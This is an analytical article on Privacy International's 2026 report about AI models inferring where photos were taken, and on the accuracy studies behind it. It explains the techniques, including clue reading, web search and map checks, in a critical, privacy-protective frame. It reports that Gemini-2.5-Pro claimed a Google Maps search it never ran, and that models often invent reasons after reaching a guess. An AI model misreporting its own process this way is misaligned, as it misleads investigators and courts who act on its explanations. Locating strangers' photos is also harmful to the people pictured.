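# AI Geolocation of Photos: Privacy International's Warning and the Evidence for It

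## What Privacy International published

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report dated 25 February 2026, is about AI models that can use what a photo shows to work out where it was taken. Its central claim is that these models can locate "any given photo", anywhere in the world, with "striking speed and accuracy". Privacy International adds that most people do not know this, and that removing the location data stored in a photo does not prevent it.

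Geolocation means working out where a photo was taken. People have long done it by eye, for instance to check whether a video of an air strike shows the town it is supposed to show. Computer scientists have been building specialist programs for it since at least 2008. Some searched a large collection of photos with known locations for the nearest match, and others divided the Earth into cells and picked the most likely one. According to Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, general-purpose AI models can now geolocate photos without any training aimed at the task.

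The models are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Chatbots that accept photos are built on them, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The user uploads a picture, types a question such as "where is this?", and gets back the name of a place or, on request, a latitude and longitude. Almost anyone with a chatbot account can now try to locate a stranger's photo, which is a large part of why Privacy International took an interest.

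### What remains when the geotag is gone

The cover of the report shows a couple on holiday. Suppose such a couple take a picture of themselves outside a café in Lisbon. Their phone saves the picture with metadata, which is data about the picture such as the time, camera model and exposure settings. If the camera app has permission to use the phone's location, the metadata also includes a geotag, which is a set of GPS coordinates, say 38.71 north and 9.14 west. Anyone who receives the original file can read the geotag in a few seconds without AI.

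The couple know about geotags, so they delete this one before posting the picture. This removes the coordinates from the file but leaves the image unchanged. Behind the couple is a steep street with a yellow tram and a pavement of small black and white stones. The menu board is in Portuguese, and half of the café's name is legible on the awning. Someone who knows Lisbon would recognise the city at once and might find the street with some patience. A vision-language model can attempt the same thing from these visible details, without the geotag.

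Privacy International's report describes this as a difference between provided and inferred data. The geotag is provided: a person or a device supplied it. The location that a model derives from the tram and the awning is inferred, and nobody supplied it at all. The couple may have thought about the first and made a decision. They had no similar chance with the second, because the inferred location did not exist until somebody put the photo to a model, perhaps years later and without their knowledge. (This also makes inferred locations an awkward fit for data protection law, much of which is easiest to apply to information that a person knowingly hands over.)

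Inferred locations are also less reliable than GPS. A phone's GPS reading outdoors is usually accurate to within several metres, while an inferred location is a guess that can be on the wrong continent. A wrong guess can still do harm, because it may be treated as fact about where a real person was. How worried people should be therefore depends a good deal on how often the guesses are right and how close they come.

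### Who was behind it

Privacy International is a London-based charity that has campaigned for privacy as a human right since 1990. The Charity Commission's register entry, *PRIVACY INTERNATIONAL*, lists among the charity's activities monitoring surveillance methods and working for privacy protections at national and international level. It is a relatively small organisation, with an income of about £2.4 million in the year to 31 January 2025. It is also an advocate, and the introduction to *Nowhere to Hide?* states that the report concentrates on risks, though it accepts that geolocation may help investigative journalists and people who develop robots.

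University researchers made the measurements. The report is one product of PRIV-LOC ("Assessing and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Vision-Language Models in Image-based Geolocation ..."), a research collaboration between Privacy International and researchers at the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology. Shoaib Ehsan of Southampton, Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Michael Milford of Queensland led the project. All three also co-wrote the accuracy study by Grainge and colleagues, which lists only university affiliations for its five authors.

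Most of the money came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. PRIV-LOC was one of 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications for a seed grant of up to £200,000, according to the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. External reviewers cut the field to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. Two programmes of UK Research and Innovation, the country's public research funder, provided additional support. The report lists state surveillance among its main concerns, which is at least some evidence that its government funder did not dictate the contents.

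When it announced the awards, the UK AI Security Institute described the privacy work it was funding as developing ways "to prevent geolocation of individuals through vision AI systems". That aim is more practical than the one *Nowhere to Hide?* mostly pursues. The project's name refers to both assessment and mitigation, but the report covers assessment much more fully.

The report also drew on an expert workshop in September 2025. Attendees included Foeke Postma, an investigator and trainer at Bellingcat, which locates photos and videos as part of its journalism. A year later, in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested newer models. A workshop like this can add the experience of people who do geolocation for a living but not accuracy figures, for which the report relies on the universities' study.

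### What the report measured

*Nowhere to Hide?* covers the models' capabilities, possible benefits, a long list of risks, and the law, in that order, and ends with brief conclusions. The kind of evidence differs from part to part. Only the part on capabilities rests on the project's own measurements, for which the project measured the models' accuracy.

To measure accuracy, researchers need photos whose true position they already know. Grainge and colleagues took geotagged pictures, removed the metadata, and asked each model for its best guess, including a latitude and longitude. They then calculated the distance d between the guess and the truth with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest route between two points over the surface of a sphere:

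d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ · cos φ′ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here r is the radius of the Earth (6,371 km), φ and φ′ are the true and guessed latitudes, Δφ is the difference between them, and Δλ is the difference in longitude. A guess with the right longitude but a latitude off by a hundredth of a degree misses by 1.1 km.

Each photo gives one distance, and there are two common ways to sum up a whole set of them. One is the share of guesses within 1 km, that is, the percentage of test photos for which the guess lies at most 1 km from the true place. Researchers call this street-level accuracy. The other is the median error, the distance that half of the guesses fall within and half exceed. The two can disagree badly. Here are two invented models and the same five photos, with the errors in kilometres:

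| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Within 1 km | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 30 | 400 | 6,000 | 40% | 30 km |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 0% | 4 km |

By median error, model B is much the better of the two. It always finds the right town, or nearly. But it never gets within 1 km, whereas model A does so for two photos out of five and is hopeless on the rest. Someone who wants to know roughly where a picture comes from should prefer B. Someone who is hiding from a violent former partner has more to fear from A, since a precise hit on a single photo may be enough. (Averaging the errors would be worse than either measure, because one wild guess swamps the result: model A's mean error is nearly 1,300 km.)

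Grainge and colleagues' main result is that the best of 25 models placed 61% of photos resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location. They also report shares for larger distances but no median errors, which is a sensible choice for a study about privacy.

"Street-level" slightly overstates the precision of this measure. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 square kilometres, which would hold some 31,000 people in a city district with 10,000 residents per square kilometre. A guess at the right doorstep counts the same as one 900 metres away, so the measure cannot show how often a model finds an actual address. Even a low score is far better than chance, though, since a random guess on the Earth's land surface would fall within 1 km of the right spot about once in 47 million tries.

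The measurements still do not establish two parts of the central claim. One is "any given photo", since a figure for one kind of photo cannot be assumed to hold for all photos. The other is speed, since neither the report nor the study contains any data on how long a model took to answer. The speed claim is easy to believe, because chatbots generally reply in seconds or minutes and an investigator working by hand may need hours. It would still have been worth measuring, because time and cost per photo determine whether a person can locate only a handful of pictures or work through everything a stranger has ever posted.

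### What it argued and what it proposed

*Nowhere to Hide?* supports most of the risks it describes with argument and other people's research. Privacy International sorts these risks into twelve groups. Identifying and tracking people, gendered threats, surveillance by authoritarian governments, and commercial exploitation follow fairly directly from the ability to locate photos. For these, the accuracy study shows that a model can often find where a photo was taken, but an accuracy test can't show who would use that ability, against whom, or whether they could have done just as well without it.

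Four of the twelve concern the data used to train a model, not the photo that a user uploads. The report lists risks from training data and from the release of models; memorisation, where a model retains pieces of its training data and may leak them; membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a particular item was in the training data; and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from the model. These are known problems for machine learning in general and would exist even for a model that could not geolocate photos, so they do not strengthen the case about geolocation. The 61% figure neither supports nor undermines them.

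The list ends with structural biases in data, psychological and social effects, and dual use (the same ability can serve good and bad purposes). Privacy International also warns of a chilling effect on expression and assembly, because people who expect others to be able to locate their photos may post less or stay away from a protest. This is plausible, but it depends on what people believe about the technology, and Privacy International itself says most people have not heard of it yet.

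The report calls for disclosure of error rates, rules for procurement, auditable documentation, technical protection and continued collaboration. Error rates matter for procurement because a police force that buys a geolocation system ought to know how often it is wrong, and on what kinds of photo, before an officer acts on one of its guesses. As the invented models show, a single error rate would not be enough. The call for auditable documentation responds to a problem Privacy International raises about closed commercial models, where outsiders can see the answer but have trouble finding out how the model reached it.

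Of the proposals, technical protection would matter most to the couple in Lisbon, but the accuracy study did not test any protections. Procurement rules would do little for them, because such rules bind institutions that buy systems through a formal process, and the person looking for the couple may have only an ordinary chatbot account.

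## How a model infers a place from a photo's contents

Without a geotag, a photo file doesn't directly give the photo's location, so a program that locates the photo must already contain information about what places look like. The first programs used a large collection of geotagged pictures. A vision-language model stores this information in its parameters, largely as a by-product of training for other purposes.

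### The specialist programs

Hays and Efros (2008), in *IM2GPS*, located a new photo by finding similar ones. They collected more than 6 million geotagged pictures, mostly snapshots such as holiday photos, from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Their program, Im2GPS, reduced every picture to a list of numbers, computed the same numbers for the new photo, and found the pictures with the closest numbers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the work, the numbers described the photo's composition, its textures and colours, and the number and direction of its lines, not the clothing, street signs or plants a person might look for. The method did up to 30 times better than chance, but it could easily match a beach to another with the same light on a different ocean.

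Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016), in *PlaNet*, replaced matching with sorting. They divided the Earth into large cells, split any cell that contained more than 10,000 of their photos into four, and repeated this until no cell was over the limit. Then they threw away cells with fewer than 50 photos. That left 26,263 cells, tiny in big cities and enormous in empty country, with none at all over most of the oceans. They trained a neural network on 91 million geotagged photos from the web. For each photo the network gives every cell i a score zᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

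pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training adjusts the network so that the probability it assigns to the correct cell rises towards 1 and the probabilities of the others fall towards 0. For a new photo, the network produces a probability map of the world. A picture of a fjord produced two peaks, one in Norway and one in New Zealand, similar to what a person might reasonably guess.

On the 237 test photos that Hays and Efros had used, PlaNet placed 8.4% within 1 km of where they were taken, against 2.5% for an improved Im2GPS, though PlaNet had 14 times as much training data. On 2.3 million Flickr photos with hardly any filtering, PlaNet's figure fell to 3.6%. Weyand and colleagues also built a version that used whole albums, which did 50% better than the single-photo version. Other photos in an album can help place one that has few clues of its own. For example, a photo of a croissant was probably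 taken in Paris if the same album includes the Eiffel Tower.

The third approach gives photos and places a shared representation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, describe how GeoCLIP, a program from 2023, does this. One network turns a photo I into a vector, f(I). Another turns a location L into a vector of the same length, g(L). Training on 4.72 million geotagged images makes a photo's vector point in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own location, and away from those of other places. The measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between them:

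s(I, L) = f(I) · g(L) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(L)‖)

To locate a new photo, GeoCLIP compares the photo's vector with the vectors of a long list of candidate locations and returns the best match. The list contains coordinates instead of pictures, so information about how a place looks is stored in the network rather than in a photo archive.

PIGEON, also from 2023, divided the world into cells and used learned links between images and places. Its developers claimed it beat the best players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people place Street View scenes on a map. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) doubt that machines have overtaken the best humans. In their test, the 2025 world champion named the right country for 97% of scenes and the best general-purpose model for 91%, though they concede that the gap is small and probably depends on the set-up.

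Specialist methods are still improving. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a vector representing a location, guided by the photo. Run several times on the same photo, it can return several plausible places. This is useful because a pine forest in Canada looks much like one in Siberia, and training can't supply a difference that isn't in the photo.

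### How a general model picks up the ability

A vision-language model usually has two main parts. Developers train the first, an image encoder, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. In the most common method, the encoder learns to match each picture with its own caption rather than another picture's, much as GeoCLIP matches pictures with coordinates. Captions often name places, and an encoder can better tell "tram in Lisbon" from "tram in Melbourne" if it registers the paving, the tiles and the slope of the street. Training therefore rewards it for picking up these details, even though its developers did not set out to build a geolocation program.

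The second part is a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text. Developers convert the encoder's output into a form that the language model can process alongside words, then train the combination on questions and answers about images. The combined model can then link what is visible in a photo to facts learned from text. For example, a guidebook may mention that only one district of a city has gas lamps, or a local newspaper may report that a bakery has three branches. A program like PlaNet could use such a fact only if enough of its training photos illustrated it.

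In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models on 2,524 street-level photos of places where Foursquare users had checked in. GeoCLIP placed 7.5% of the photos within 2 km of their true location, while Google's Gemini-3.0-Flash, a general model, placed 23.3% within that distance. Some developers may add geotagged photos to their training data, but outsiders can't check because the makers of closed models don't publish that data.

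### One street, from continent to kerb

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example using a photo of a shopping street seen from above. The photo shows several storeys of flats over the shops, black streetlights, festive lighting, red kerbs and white road markings. The shop names Sephora and Blue Nile are legible, and a third, Pinstripes, is faint in the distance.

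The buildings, road markings and mix of retailers place the scene in the United States, which settles both continent and country. In a photo without shops, vegetation and climate usually indicate the continent, and roadside objects indicate the country. One expert whom Talreja and colleagues recruited used snow poles along a road to narrow the location to the Nordic countries, then identified Norway from the dashes at the road's edge, which are long in Norway and short in Sweden.

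Red kerbs and new flats are found in many American suburbs. The shops narrow it down, mainly because few streets would have all of them. Suppose there were 1,000 such streets in the country, and that 20% of them had the first shop, 5% the second and 1% the third. If the shops were spread independently, the expected number of streets with all three would be 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1, so a street with all three is quite likely the only one. These numbers are invented, and the real figure would be higher because expensive shops cluster. For the photo, the model named Texas, then Austin, then a development called Domain Northside. The street layout fitted, and the model gave coordinates and named the residential building where the picture was likely taken.

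The model's explanation narrows the location in orderly steps. It gave this combination of shops in a modern outdoor centre as strong evidence for Texas. But the combination points to Texas only for someone who already knows of the centre in Austin, so the model may well have recognised the development first and filled in the state afterwards.

### GeoTrace

The example comes from a test of GeoTrace, a method that makes a model list the visible clues before guessing, then narrow the location from country to street using web searches. The model should stop at a broader level if the evidence doesn't support a more precise guess.

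Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos. They took 319 from two older collections that researchers commonly use as tests, 97 from a set of Californian photos, 63 from the street-imagery site Mapillary, and 46 from eight members of their research group. The photos are split fairly evenly between natural, urban and residential scenes, with a smaller group centred on people. They are spread less evenly across the world, with 199 from North America and 39 from Africa.

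To exclude landmarks, they first had an image-text model score each picture for its similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a landmark", and discarded those above a threshold. They then checked the rest by eye and removed famous sights, identifiable points of interest and visible metadata. Some text remained, including the shop names in Austin. Another photo shows legible ship names in San Diego, next to a sign about a tall ship of California. The photos lack famous landmarks, but some contain text that a patient person could use with a search engine to come close to finding the location.

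Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the photos (135) within 1 km, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 16.95% (89). Within 25 km, they placed 58.48% and 48.38%. Gemini's median error was 9.24 km and its mean error 521 km, so most guesses were roughly right and a few were far off. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, with a median error of 28.86 km and a mean of 1,321 km. Both are cheaper models, and better results were possible in 2026. Their 1 km shares are well below the 61% that Grainge and colleagues reported for the best model on photos resembling social media posts, but the two tests used different photos and models.

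Shi and colleagues put the cost at 17.3 cents per photo for Gemini and 11.7 cents for GPT-5-mini, though their totals of $95.38 and $64.46, divided by 525, give about 18 and 12 cents. Either way, a few hundred photos cost less than $100, which matters to anyone worried about someone searching a stranger's whole account.

They also ran GPT-5-mini on the same photos with simpler methods, and with GeoMiner, an earlier method that also guides the model through the task:

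| GPT-5-mini | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 2,500 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked directly | 7.62% | 39.24% | 86.29% |
| Asked directly, with web search | 11.05% | 37.52% | 83.43% |
| GeoMiner | 9.33% | 48.00% | 87.62% |
| GeoTrace | 16.95% | 48.38% | 87.05% |

The last column hardly changes because the model can already identify the continent from one look at the photo, so a more careful method adds little. In the first column, GeoTrace more than doubles the result with the same model and photos. A test that simply asks a model for its best guess can therefore understate what a determined user would get from it.

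Shi and colleagues examined Gemini's written reasoning for the photos it located successfully. When it came within 1 km, the most common clue was signage (69.2% of photos), followed by small street fixtures (65.7%), the architecture of buildings (55.9%), road infrastructure (54.5%) and language or script (32.9%). For coarse localisation, within 200 km, the main clues were the type of environment (79.7%), plants and climate (75.4% each) and terrain (48.3%). They conclude that broad features of a scene establish the region, while small local details narrow it down to the street.

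This is very plausible, but the counts alone are weak support for it. Shi and colleagues left out the photos that Gemini got wrong, so signs may have been just as common in those. The counts also rely on the model's own account of what it used. The same paper gives better support elsewhere. When Shi and colleagues' defence, GeoShift, altered a few small details in each photo, precise hits fell steeply.

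### What search and maps add

In the table, GPT-5-mini placed more photos within 1 km when it could search the web, but slightly fewer within 25 km. Searching can lead a model to abandon a good guess as well as confirm one.

In *REVERSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) trace the failures to how a model chooses which part of the photo to look at, what to search for, and which results to believe. A model may search for the most eye-catching object when a duller one would have been more informative, or it may find the right place among the results but pick a lookalike. They trained a small open-weight model to make each of these choices better. It can zoom in, search for similar images and search for text.

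The last choice needed some care. During training the model had to mark which search results were useful, and a badly designed reward would teach it to mark everything. Say that a search returns ten results of which two are useful. A model that marks all ten finds both useful ones, and a common accuracy score, F1, gives it 0.33 for no judgement whatever. Li and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

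MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of useful and useless results that the model marked, and FN and TN are the numbers of useful and useless results that it left unmarked. If the model marks every result, TN and FN are both zero, and the score is 0 by convention. If it marks only the two useful results, the score is 1.

On Im2GPS3k, a standard set of 2,997 photos, the trained model placed 22.5% within 1 km of their true location, compared with 10.5% for an untrained model of the same family and twice the size. Not all of this gain is due to search, since the training also included about 4 million geotagged photos. On YFCC4k, which contains more everyday scenes, the trained model placed only 27.5% within 25 km, while a method that compares photos with a database placed 35.9%. Li and colleagues explain that searching helps little when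 a photo contains nothing distinctive to search for.

Zhang and colleagues' GEO-Detective, an agent built on existing models, first rates how hard a photo looks and then chooses its tools, which include a search for similar images across the web. They tested it with OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 Flickr photos and stress that it gave up much less often than o3 alone. They count "unknown" as a wrong answer, which hides something. Their figures also allow a split between wrong answers and no answer, provided that an "unknown" names no country:

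| Photos | Method | Right country | Wrong country | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate (281) | o3 alone | 60.1% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| Moderate (281) | GEO-Detective | 57.7% | 16.0% | 26.3% |
| Difficult (349) | o3 alone | 35.5% | 18.7% | 45.8% |
| Difficult (349) | GEO-Detective | 40.1% | 37.3% | 22.6% |

On difficult photos, the agent's share of correct answers rose by less than five percentage points, while its share of wrong answers rose by almost nineteen. Zhang and colleagues present the drop in "unknown" answers as a greater threat to privacy, and for some people it is. It is also a different kind of threat, because someone who trusts the agent's answers is now about twice as likely to get a wrong country. On moderate photos, the agent did worse on every measure except how often it gave an answer, in large part because image search returned irrelevant places that looked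 similar.

Maps can catch some of these errors. Jiang and colleagues' GeoPAVE has a model propose up to three candidate locations, then checks them against elevation, bodies of water and nearby businesses, alongside ordinary searches. If the photo shows a harbour, for example, it can reject a candidate far inland. These checks are much better at ruling out the wrong city than at finding the right street. On one set of photos, GeoPAVE placed 63.2% within 25 km of the true location, compared with 45.1% for Gemini-3.0-Flash alone, but the share within 500 m rose only from 11.1% to 13.8%. On Im2GPS3k, the gain at short range was about one percentage point or less.

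### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When asked why it placed a photo in Lisbon, a chatbot will mention a clue such as a tram. Privacy International's report illustrates the models' rationales with word clouds, which print more frequent words larger, and heatmaps, which use colour to show where something registers strongly. Both give a quick impression of what models associate with places, but neither shows whether a guess would have changed if a particular clue had been missing. One would need to know that to say the model relied on the clue.

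Heatmaps can also mislead because they look more like measurements than they are. Zhang and colleagues used GeoCLIP to produce heatmaps that coloured the parts of a photo that best matched a piece of text. When the text gave the photo's true location, the colour was scattered, often over sky and background. When the text instead described buildings, streets and signs, the colour on the same photo was concentrated on those features.

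Talreja and colleagues tested the written reasons directly. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the world champion, wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes, and a language model compared these with the tested models' explanations. Precision measures how well a model's points agree with the expert's, and recall measures how well they cover the expert's points. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). When the same method compared the experts with one another, they averaged only 56.7 out of 100, because experts don't all notice the same things. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7. For comparison, explanations that a language model made up from the place's name alone scored 18.1.

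Llama-3.2, a small open-weight model, scored 24.0 for its reasons, not far above the made-up explanations, yet it named the right country for 58% of scenes. It must have used something in the pictures that its reasons left out. GPT-4.1's reasons scored highest, but it named the right country less often (78%) than Gemini-3-Pro (90%).

Some errors were blatant, such as descriptions of signs that were not there. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, though it had no access to Google Maps or any other tool. It also called a roadside post in Czechia definitive evidence that the photo was taken in Germany. Other models gave blue sky as a reason for choosing a particular Australian state. Talreja and colleagues believe that the models often jump to a conclusion and then produce reasons to fit it. This is also the most likely explanation for the Texas step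 in Austin.

The comparison shows only how closely a model's reasons resemble an expert's, and a model could in principle reach its answer differently from an expert and still describe its method accurately. But a model that reports a map search it never ran is not describing its method accurately. The automatic judge was also imperfect, with a correlation of 0.69 with human graders. It is sensible for anyone who has to act on a guess, such as an investigator or a court, to check the photo for each detail in the explanation and to expect some to be missing.

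### Inference or recall

A model could also score highly on a test because the test photos were in its training data. Im2GPS3k and similar sets consist of public Flickr photos that have been online for many years, often with captions or tags that name the place. A model that has memorized a photo along with its caption or tags can give the location without inferring it from the photo's contents.

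Weyand and colleagues had their own training data, so they were able to compute a compact fingerprint of every picture and remove test photos that too closely resembled a training photo. Nobody outside the companies can do the same for Gemini or GPT. Wei and colleagues point out that even some earlier specialist programs trained on a large Flickr collection without removing the test photos from it, which may have inflated their scores.

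The alternative is to use new photos. Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on 500 pictures that other researchers had collected in six Californian cities in April 2025, probably too recently for the models to have trained on them. The models did well on country and state but typically named the right city for fewer than 24% of the pictures. The low city scores can't be attributed to the lack of recall alone, because the photos differ in other ways too. The cleanest test in GeoTrace's set would be the 46 pictures by the researchers' own group, but that is a small sample.

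A photo taken this morning isn't in any model's training data, but other people's photos of the same street probably are. Recognising the street is partly recall, and it works well on new photos too. Tests on old Flickr photos may therefore exaggerate how well a model locates a new photo of a rarely photographed lane, but much less so for a well-known square.

### The three training-data risks

Memorisation, the first of three technical risks that Privacy International lists, also comes closest to geolocation here. A model has memorised an item if it can reproduce the item or details specific to it, not just patterns the item shares with others. If somebody posted a picture of their house with the address in the caption, a model trained on that post might return the address years later when given the same picture. This would leak a location, but only for photos in the training data, whereas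 the report's main warning is about photos that were not in it.

Membership inference tries to determine whether an item was in a model's training data, usually by exploiting the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on items they were trained on. The attacker measures the model's error on the item and guesses "yes" if the error falls below a threshold. The attack is informative to the extent that the attacker guesses "yes" more often for items that were in the data than for items that were not. Because the result is about membership in a dataset, it helps locate a photo only in the unusual case where the dataset itself reveals the place, for example if it contains only photos from one clinic.

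In model inversion, an attacker searches for an input that would make the model respond in a certain way, hoping to reconstruct something from its training data. Applied to a geolocation model, this might produce a blurry, typical view of Lisbon, but it would not show where anyone's photo was taken.

Wei and colleagues trained a network to perform a related inversion, turning GeoCLIP's location vectors back into coordinates. It recovered 67.91% of a million test locations to within 1 km, and a single step of numerical refinement raised this to 99.10%. A company that stored such vectors instead of its customers' coordinates, believing the vectors were anonymous, would in effect still be storing the coordinates.

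## The study behind the report's accuracy figure

The 61% in Privacy International's report is the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one set of photos. Grainge and colleagues also tested the model on three other sets, where it never scored above 24%. How far the 61% applies to the photos people post depends mostly on what the first set contained.

### Models, photos and scoring

Grainge and colleagues released the study in August 2025 and published the final version that November. All 25 models were available by mid-2025. Seventeen were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. The last, Idefics, came with its training code as well as its weights.

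Im2GPS (237 photos) and Im2GPS3k (about 3,000) are the older Flickr sets. GPTGeoChat contains 1,000 photos that Grainge and colleagues say resemble social media content. OSV5 is their random sample of 500 pictures from a street-level collection covering 225 countries.

Each model received one photo at a time with the same prompt, which asked for a "speculative guess" at the country, city, neighbourhood and exact location, with reasons and coordinates. The wording and the sample answer (the Empire State Building) match a prompt in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Grainge and colleagues mention no web search or other tools.

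Only the coordinates counted towards the distance score. Over short distances, the haversine formula gives almost the same result as Pythagoras's theorem on a flat map, with the angles in radians:

d ≈ r · √( Δφ² + (cos φ · Δλ)² )

The cosine is needed because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. One degree of longitude is 111 km at the equator but only 87 km in Lisbon. Suppose the couple's café is at 38.71 north, 9.14 west, and a model outputs 38.72 north, 9.13 west. The guess is 1.11 km too far north and 0.87 km too far east, so it is off by 1.41 km and doesn't count as street-level.

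The model would fail in this way even if it named the café correctly and got the coordinates only slightly wrong. Anyone with a map could turn the name into an exact position, so the scoring somewhat understates how much an answer reveals. For much the same reason, Mendes and colleagues consider producing coordinates the less important part of the task.

### The scores

These are the results for six of the 25 models. The last column is an average over all four sets and covers both refusals and answers without coordinates.

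| Model | GPTGeoChat, within 1 km | Im2GPS, within 1 km | Im2GPS3k, within 1 km | OSV5, within 100 km | No usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 23.2% | 19.1% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 19.0% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 18.6% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 37% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (open-weight) | 36% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
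| o4-mini | 24% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 1.2% | 61.4% |

The OSV5 column is easy to misread because its threshold is 100 km instead of 1 km. A circle of that radius covers about 31,400 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium and 10,000 times the area of a 1 km circle. GPT-4.1 came within 100 km for only 58 of the 500 photos (11.6%). Its share within 1 km can't have been higher and was probably far lower, but Grainge and colleagues don't report it. They also don't explain why they chose 100 km, which is not among the distances listed in their methods (1, 25, 200 and 750 km).

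GPT-4.1 did no better on Im2GPS than GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. When Mendes and colleagues tested GPT-4V on the same photos with their own prompt, it placed 23.9% of them within 1 km. Many of these photos may contain too little information for any model to locate them.

*Where on Earth?* (2025) also found a gap this large between sets of photos. GPT-5 with web search met the strictest distance limit for 61 of 96 photos from one source and 1 of 46 from another.

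### What "resembling social media content" means

Mendes and colleagues paid annotators to choose and buy the GPTGeoChat photos from Shutterstock, a stock photo company, rather than collecting them from social media. They asked the annotators to favor everyday scenes over famous landmarks, and to prioritize photos that looked like personal posts or had text on signs or posters. Text-recognition software found text in 85% of the GPTGeoChat photos, compared with 19% of those in Im2GPS and 25% of those in Im2GPS3k.

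Mendes and colleagues wanted text because they built the set for another purpose, to test whether a model can control how much of a photo's location a chatbot reveals. That test requires photos a chatbot can locate. They write that they wanted pictures with enough clues, like those in geography guessing games, and that a large proportion of Im2GPS photos, such as one of an empty field, have too few.

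Their examples give a good idea of the contents. One photo shows a lamp with the name of a brewery pub in Aschaffenburg, Germany, and the year 1631. Another shows the names of four local election candidates in Irving, Texas. A third shows the well-known Boqueria market in Barcelona. People do post pictures like these, but they also post their dinner, dog and sofa, and the selection didn't ensure that these everyday pictures appeared as often as they do in a real account.

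The way the photos got their locations probably made the set easier still. Grainge and colleagues call the pictures in all four sets geotagged, but GPTGeoChat's coordinates came from annotators. Only some photos had a description that named the place, so the annotators also studied the pictures themselves, then looked up the coordinates on Google Maps. They found exact coordinates for 909 of the 1,000 photos. Measuring how far a guess is from the true location requires coordinates, so the photos available for an accuracy test are largely ones that a person has already located.

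Im2GPS and Im2GPS3k, by contrast, consist of pictures that people posted on a photo-sharing site. GPT-4.1's scores of 23.2% and 19.1% on them represent its accuracy on social media photos at least as well as the 61% does. These datasets are not ideal either, because their photos are old and include a lot of scenery. The 61% is best read as the accuracy for posts with many location clues, such as a street with legible shop signs. That accuracy is still alarming for someone who posts a lot of such photos.

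### How many photos the 61% rests on

All 25 GPTGeoChat scores are whole-number percentages, while the other columns contain figures such as 23.2% and 19.1%. If Grainge and colleagues had used all 909 photos with coordinates, each photo would have counted for 0.11 percentage points, and getting 25 whole numbers would have been extremely unlikely. A sample of 100 photos would always produce whole numbers.

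Mendes and colleagues had divided their set into 400 photos for training, 500 for testing and 100 for development. Grainge and colleagues probably used the group of 100, though they don't mention it and describe the set as having 1,000 images. (They could have rounded this one column, but there is no obvious reason why they would.)

If so, 61% means 61 photos. The usual 95% margin of error, in percentage points, is

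1.96 · √( 61 · 39 / 100 ) ≈ 9.6

which gives a range of roughly 51% to 71%. This allows only for luck in which 100 photos they used, not for the way the annotators chose the whole set. The gap between GPTGeoChat and Im2GPS is much too large to be luck. The ranking at the top is another matter. Grainge and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 significantly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on 100 photos its lead would be a single photo.

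### Refusals and other failures

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini look much weaker than GPT-4.1 in the table, but they often failed to answer. Averaged over the four sets, o4-mini gave no usable answer in 61.4% of cases and o3 in 33.1%. Grainge and colleagues attribute o4-mini's failures largely to refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

The distance scores fit the full number of photos in each set, so Grainge and colleagues apparently counted a failure as a miss. If a model fails on a share f of the photos, and comes within 1 km on a share a of those it does answer, its score is

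s = a · (1 − f)

For o4-mini on GPTGeoChat, this gives a = 24 / 0.386, or about 62%. For o3 it gives 37 / 0.669, or about 55%. GPT-4.1 almost always answered, so its 61% needs no adjustment. The three models may have been about equally accurate on the photos for which they gave a location. These estimates are rough because the failure rates on GPTGeoChat alone could differ from the averages, and o4-mini may have refused photos that were harder or easier than the rest.

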